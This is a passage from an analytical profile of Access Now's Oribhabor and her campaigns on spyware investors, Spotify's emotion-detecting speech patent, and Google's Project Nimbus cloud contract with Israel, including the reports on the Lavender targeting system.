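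Krapiva and Oribhabor recommended that companies refuse customers with a history of abuse, write human rights conditions into contracts, and build in "killswitches" that disable a tool and block updates. They also wanted the tools to leave traces that victims could use in court. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cellebrite is now moving to subscription licences that stop working when they expire. This partly meets the demand for killswitches, and may be more reliable than a remote command, which might never reach a machine that the police keep offline. But an abusive customer could still use the tool until the licence ran out.

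#### Pension funds and Paragon

Three months later Access Now approached investors again. Khan and Oribhabor (2026) announced in *Beware of spyware* that it had written to four pension funds on 28 September about their investment in AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm in Florida. AE Industrial bought the spyware company Paragon Solutions in 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, a US company it also owns. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that somebody had targeted about 90 of its users with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. Journalists and human rights workers came forward in the following weeks.

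Access Now had already joined other human rights and press freedom groups in an open letter to Paragon and its owner, AE Industrial, in June 2025 (Access Now, *Paragon*, 2025). That October, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked AE Industrial and REDLattice how they were dealing with concerns that US immigration authorities might misuse Graphite, but neither replied.

Pension funds are a sensible next choice because they supply much of the money that private equity firms invest. They usually have no say in running the companies a firm buys, but they can ask questions and decline to invest in its next fund. Campaigners had turned to pension funds before, when Novalpina Capital took over NSO Group in 2019. CyberScoop's *Rights groups probe investments in NSO Group's private equity firm* described the pension funds behind Novalpina as playing an unexpected role in that dispute. None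 of the four funds that Access Now wrote to in 2026 appears to have replied publicly.

On the day of the letters, REDLattice announced that it would go public on the Nasdaq stock exchange around the end of the year. In *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026), Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said that going public would require more disclosure and give shareholders "real levers", including votes and divestment. The influence of those votes will depend on who keeps control of the company, which was the problem at Alphabet.

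The finances also count against the argument that abuse threatens profits. Paragon and REDLattice had combined revenue of 267 million dollars in the year to June 2026, up 29%, even though that year began after the WhatsApp disclosure. The figures don't separate the two companies, so Paragon may have lost some business because of the scandal. But the scandal did not stop the group growing or deter all investors. Pension funds may need to hear that this investment is wrong as well as risky.

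### Outside seats

Oribhabor sits on the board of Heartland Initiative, according to Match Group's biography of her, which doesn't give the date she joined. The role is closely related to her investor work, because Heartland helped write the 2022 surveillance guide. Heartland and three other organisations recently found that at least 182 pension funds had invested in companies developing high-risk AI systems. The Business & Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future?* warns that people saving for retirement may be unknowingly funding technology for targeting or watching civilians.

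She also co-chairs the New York City Bar Association's Business and Human Rights Committee. The association first set up a working group to recommend whether it should endorse the UN Guiding Principles and, if so, how to teach lawyers and the public about them. It adopted the group's policy statement in June 2020, according to its *Business & Human Rights Committee*. Companies often ask their lawyers what the law requires, so lawyers who know the Principles can advise them to do more. Oribhabor also belongs to the association's International Human Rights Committee and to Blacks of the American Society of International Law.

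In her third outside role, she advises a company in the industry she criticises. Match Group lists her among the ten members of its Advisory Council, which recommends ways to make its dating platforms safer. Most of the others come from organisations that deal with sexual violence, trafficking, scams or discrimination, and she is the only one from a digital rights group. That perspective is useful because safety measures such as identity checks or message scanning can require the company to collect more private information. Match Group does not say whether it pays the members or has to follow their advice.

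## How did AI become part of the work?

Oribhabor has dealt with AI mostly as a matter of company conduct. Her two best-documented cases concern a Spotify patent for reading emotions from speech (2021) and Google's cloud services for the Israeli government (2024). In both, she asked whether the company had looked for the harm it might do to people and what it had done about it, as she would for any other product.

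### Spotify's speech-recognition patent

*Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021) described software that chooses music by listening to the user. Spotify applied for the patent in February 2018, and the US patent office granted it on 12 January 2021. Streaming services often ask new users for their age, gender and favourite artists. Spotify thought this tedious and wanted software to work out the answers from the user's voice.

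The software would recognise the words in a voice recording. It would also estimate the speaker's emotional state, gender, age and accent from the sound of the voice, and their surroundings from background noise such as traffic, birdsong or other people talking. It would then combine all this with the user's listening history and friends' profiles to play or suggest a track.

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state* quoted a simple version of the invention that sorts emotions into happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral. It feeds intonation, stress and rhythm into a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating something hidden (the speaker's mood) from a sequence of observations (the sounds a microphone picks up). Pitch and vocal tract length would give the speaker's rough age.

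On 2 April 2021, Oribhabor and three colleagues, Jennifer Brody, Eric Null and Daniel Leufer, wrote to Daniel Ek on behalf of Access Now (2021) and asked Spotify to abandon the technology. They had four objections:

- Spotify wants people to keep listening, so it would have a reason to manipulate their emotions, for example by keeping a depressed user depressed.
- Software that guesses gender from a voice would misgender trans people and force non-binary people into one of two categories. Its recommendations would also push men and women towards stereotypes.
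- A microphone that was always on would pick up intimate conversations and could reveal how many people were in the room.
- Hackers and governments would want the data.

Oribhabor said in Access Now's *Dear Spotify* (2021) that there was "absolutely no valid reason" for Spotify to even attempt to detect these things. That is too strong, since better recommendations are a reason, though a weak one. The letter's better argument was that Spotify already knew a great deal about its users, down to the neighbourhoods they lived in, and that the "inconvenience" it wanted to spare them was really their chance to consent to profiling.

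Some of the objections depend on whether the software works. Spotify can hardly exploit a user's sadness if the software can't recognise it, although it could still do harm by mistake. The privacy and security objections don't depend on accuracy, because Spotify would be collecting the speech either way, but they do depend on how it builds the product. Oribhabor and her colleagues relied on press reports for the claim that the microphone would always be on, and a version that listened only when the user pressed a button would be much less intrusive. The objection about gender applies whether or not the software is accurate, because inaccurate software misgenders people and even accurate software can steer them towards stereotypes.

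The four signatories doubted that emotion recognition works. They cited a 2019 review of research on facial expressions and argued that many of the same criticisms applied to speech. Later tests on speech give their doubts some support. At the Odyssey 2024 contest, which used recordings from podcasts, the winning system scored about 36% on a measure of accuracy averaged over eight emotions. Newer systems may do better, but the "correct" answers in this kind of test come from listeners who judge how the speaker sounds. Even a perfect score would show only that the software matches those listeners' judgments, and people can sound cheerful when they aren't.

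The letter also asked whether Spotify had done human rights due diligence on the technology, how it would protect the data, and how it responded to government requests for user information. The first question was appropriate even at the patent stage, because under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should start due diligence as early as possible in a new activity. But the letter overstated the standard by saying that companies have a "duty" to respect and promote users' rights, a term the Guiding Principles reserve for states. EU data protection law, which the letter also cited, does impose duties on companies.

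#### Spotify's reply and the demand for a promise

Spotify answered on 15 April, a day before the deadline. In a letter to Oribhabor, Spotify (2021) said it "has never implemented the technology described in the patent" and had no plans to do so. Its chief legal officer, Horacio Gutierrez, said the company does not build everything it patents. Axios' *Scoop*, an early report on Access Now's letter, had made the same point. Gutierrez did not say whether Spotify had done due diligence on the technology or how the company dealt with government requests.

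Access Now was pleased with the reply but also wanted a public commitment. Spotify could still change its plans, or profit from the invention by licensing or selling it to somebody else. On 4 May, Access Now and the US campaign group Fight for the Future organised a second letter, *Coalition Letter to Spotify* (2021), signed by more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations. The signatories included the guitarist Tom Morello, the rapper Talib Kweli, Amnesty International and Heartland Initiative, on whose board Oribhabor now sits. They asked Spotify to promise never to "use, license, sell, or monetize" the technology. They also argued that software can't guess musical taste from an accent without treating some ways of speaking as normal, and that the technology would worsen inequality in the music industry.

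The wording of this promise was sensible. A US patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. By keeping the patent without using or licensing it, Spotify could keep the method off the US market until about 2038, whereas giving up the patent would have let any company use it. Competitors could still develop different methods.

Spotify did not respond by the deadline of 18 May, according to Access Now's *Spotify, don't spy* (2021). On 4 November Access Now wrote to ask Spotify's biggest investors to demand the commitment. Brody, who spoke for Access Now in the announcement, said investors who did nothing would be complicit in putting profit over people. The announcement also claimed that Spotify had "promised" never to use the technology in its products, but Access Now was still campaigning because Spotify had not made that promise.

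#### What European law now allows

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover music apps, but a company that used such software in one would have to tell its users and meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems once those apply. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. This might cover an app that keeps a depressed user depressed, but that would be hard to prove.

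Another ban covers software that uses biometric data to sort people by traits such as race or sexual orientation, but the listed traits do not include gender or age. Spotify could therefore probably launch in Europe much of what it patented, provided it complied with data protection law. The promise Access Now asked for would have gone further than current law does.

### Google, Project Nimbus and Lavender

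On 16 May 2024, Access Now wrote to Google about Gaza, having already challenged the company over its Saudi cloud region. *Hey Google* announced the open letter, addressed to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The letter called on Google to disclose how the Israeli authorities used its technology, what due diligence it had done, and what steps it had taken to reduce any harm. The immediate reason was a series of reports that the Israeli military was using AI to choose bombing targets. Access Now discussed those reports together with Google's contracts, but there was much less evidence about Google's role.

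#### What journalists reported about Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military used an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people for assassination (Fortune, 2024). Their sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, cited their figures that Lavender had identified as many as 37,000 potential targets and had an error rate of about 10%. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked several thousand people.

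Longreads (2024) reproduced a passage in which one officer called the human approval a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, only to check that it was male. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked marked people so the military could bomb their family homes once they were inside.

The IDF, Israel's military, denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody was one. It said the supposed system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. Whether the system was a database matters less than whether analysts did these checks, because officers could also approve names from a database in 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, noted that nobody can fully verify the reports without access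 to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

#### What was known about Google

None of this showed that Lavender ran on Google's cloud. Google's main link to the Israeli government was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud computing and AI since 2021. In April 2024, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* (2024) reported that the defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud. Under a draft contract from that March, during the war, Google would charge the ministry more than $1 million for helping to give more units access. TIME also wrote that there was no evidence of the ministry using Google Cloud for targeting, although Google employees said the company could see little of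 what such a customer was doing.

The evidence about Google Photos, a consumer service, was more specific. Access Now later cited a New York Times report that Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers used its search function to recognise faces in Gaza. In November 2023 soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint after a system partly based on Google's service reportedly misidentified him. Abu Toha said interrogators beat him before his release.

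Google said that Nimbus served ministries such as finance, healthcare, transport and education, and that the work was "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Intercept (2024) also quoted Google's assurance that the ministries had agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But a contract "not directed at" military work can still allow it, and Google's list of ministries left out the defence ministry.

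### What would "directly linked" require of Google?

In the announcement, Oribhabor said that Google was deepening its partnership with a customer that used "similar tools" to abuse human rights, and so "risks being directly linked to those abuses". A direct link is less serious than causing harm or contributing to it, but the harm must still be connected to the company's operations, products or services. Selling payroll software to a defence ministry does not link a company to every airstrike, but Google is directly linked to what happened to Abu Toha if Google Photos helped soldiers pick him out.

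Whether Nimbus linked Google to the bombing depended on what the military ran on it. Oribhabor did not claim to know this, so she spoke of a risk, and Access Now asked for disclosure. Her "Tech and conflict" guide had already called for heightened due diligence in wartime. For Google, this meant finding out which units used which services and how those services affected the war. If it found a link to abuses, it would have to use its leverage, for example by withdrawing AI tools or suspending a unit's access, and consider ending the contract if that failed.

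Access Now took a stronger position in a later article on Gaza. It called on technology companies to stop selling surveillance and dual-use technology, and to end or suspend any business with Israel that might contribute to its unlawful presence in the occupied territories. It also cited a legal opinion that technology companies might be contributing directly to violations of the laws of war, a more serious charge than Oribhabor's.

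#### How much leverage did Google have?

A year after the letter, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) described a confidential report Google prepared before it won the contract. Google expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software, and it could not restrict what information the government moved to the cloud. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. Google estimated that its planned cloud data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

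These documents make Oribhabor's case stronger. Early on, Google had done part of the due diligence she was asking about. It had identified a risk of human rights violations and taken expert advice, but then accepted a contract that left it little power to act on either. It is unclear whether Google got the extra assurances its staff recommended. When reporters asked whether the companies could cut off service, a lawyer at the Israeli finance ministry said the tender did not allow it.

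According to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google and Amazon also agreed in the contract to send Israel a coded "wink" if another country made them hand over Israeli data and forbade them to say so. The signal would reportedly be sent as payments.

In 2025, Microsoft suspended some cloud and AI services to the Israeli military after the Guardian and +972 reported on how the military used them, which suggests that a cloud company can still act during a war. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) published a letter, signed by Access Now and others, that asked Microsoft to also suspend any other business contributing to grave abuses. Google may have less freedom to act under its own contract, but it agreed to the terms.

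#### What has Google done since?

Google ignored the May 2024 letter, according to Access Now. EFF (2024) then asked Google what due diligence it had done before signing Nimbus and what it had since done about reports of abuse. Google repeatedly promised to answer, but more than a year and a half later EFF had seen no meaningful action. In April 2025, Google also did not respond to an invitation to address similar allegations (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google did not respond to the allegations over its complicity*, 2025). A press report collected by the Centre cited documents showing that Israel's military was still seeking Google's latest AI technology in November 2024.

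On 4 February 2025, Google changed the AI principles it had adopted in 2018 after staff protested against one of its contracts. According to a letter from three US senators (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), Google removed its pledges not to develop AI for weapons, for surveillance that violated international norms, or for purposes that contravened international law and human rights. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with principles of international law and human rights.

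The new wording is much harder to hold Google to, because people can disagree about what oversight is appropriate. When Facebook adopted its human rights policy in 2021, Oribhabor valued it as a specific commitment that critics could point to, but Google showed that a company can delete such a commitment. A few months after Google's change, Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how customers' military and surveillance uses affected human rights. It cited the AI principles as one reason further oversight was unnecessary. By April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers were asking Pichai to refuse classified work for the US military, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

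The allegations have also become more serious. Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2026) warned Google's executives on 19 May that they and the company could face civil and criminal liability. It alleged that Israel's military and its contractors had used AI tools supplied through Nimbus for targeting in Gaza. The notice relies largely on press investigations, and no court has ruled on this claim. A month earlier EFF, which also wants Google to act, had acknowledged that there was not conclusive public evidence of misuse for every company involved. EFF argued that a company should act on a credible risk without waiting for proof, which is also the best argument for Oribhabor's letter. Google can find out what its customers are doing far more easily than its critics can, even with the limits in its contract.

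### Has Oribhabor said anything about AI more recently?

Oribhabor does not appear to have made any public statement on generative AI, AI regulation or AI safety in 2025 or 2026. The items Access Now lists under her name for those years are about transparency reports, Cellebrite and investment in spyware.

On 15 June 2026, Access Now joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals in calling for an immediate halt to the use of AI in the military "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. The statement appears on Access Now's *Business and Human Rights* page, so it falls within Oribhabor's field, but Access Now does not attribute it to her. The signatories also demand far more than she did in 2024, when she asked one company to show that its tools were not being used for abuses.
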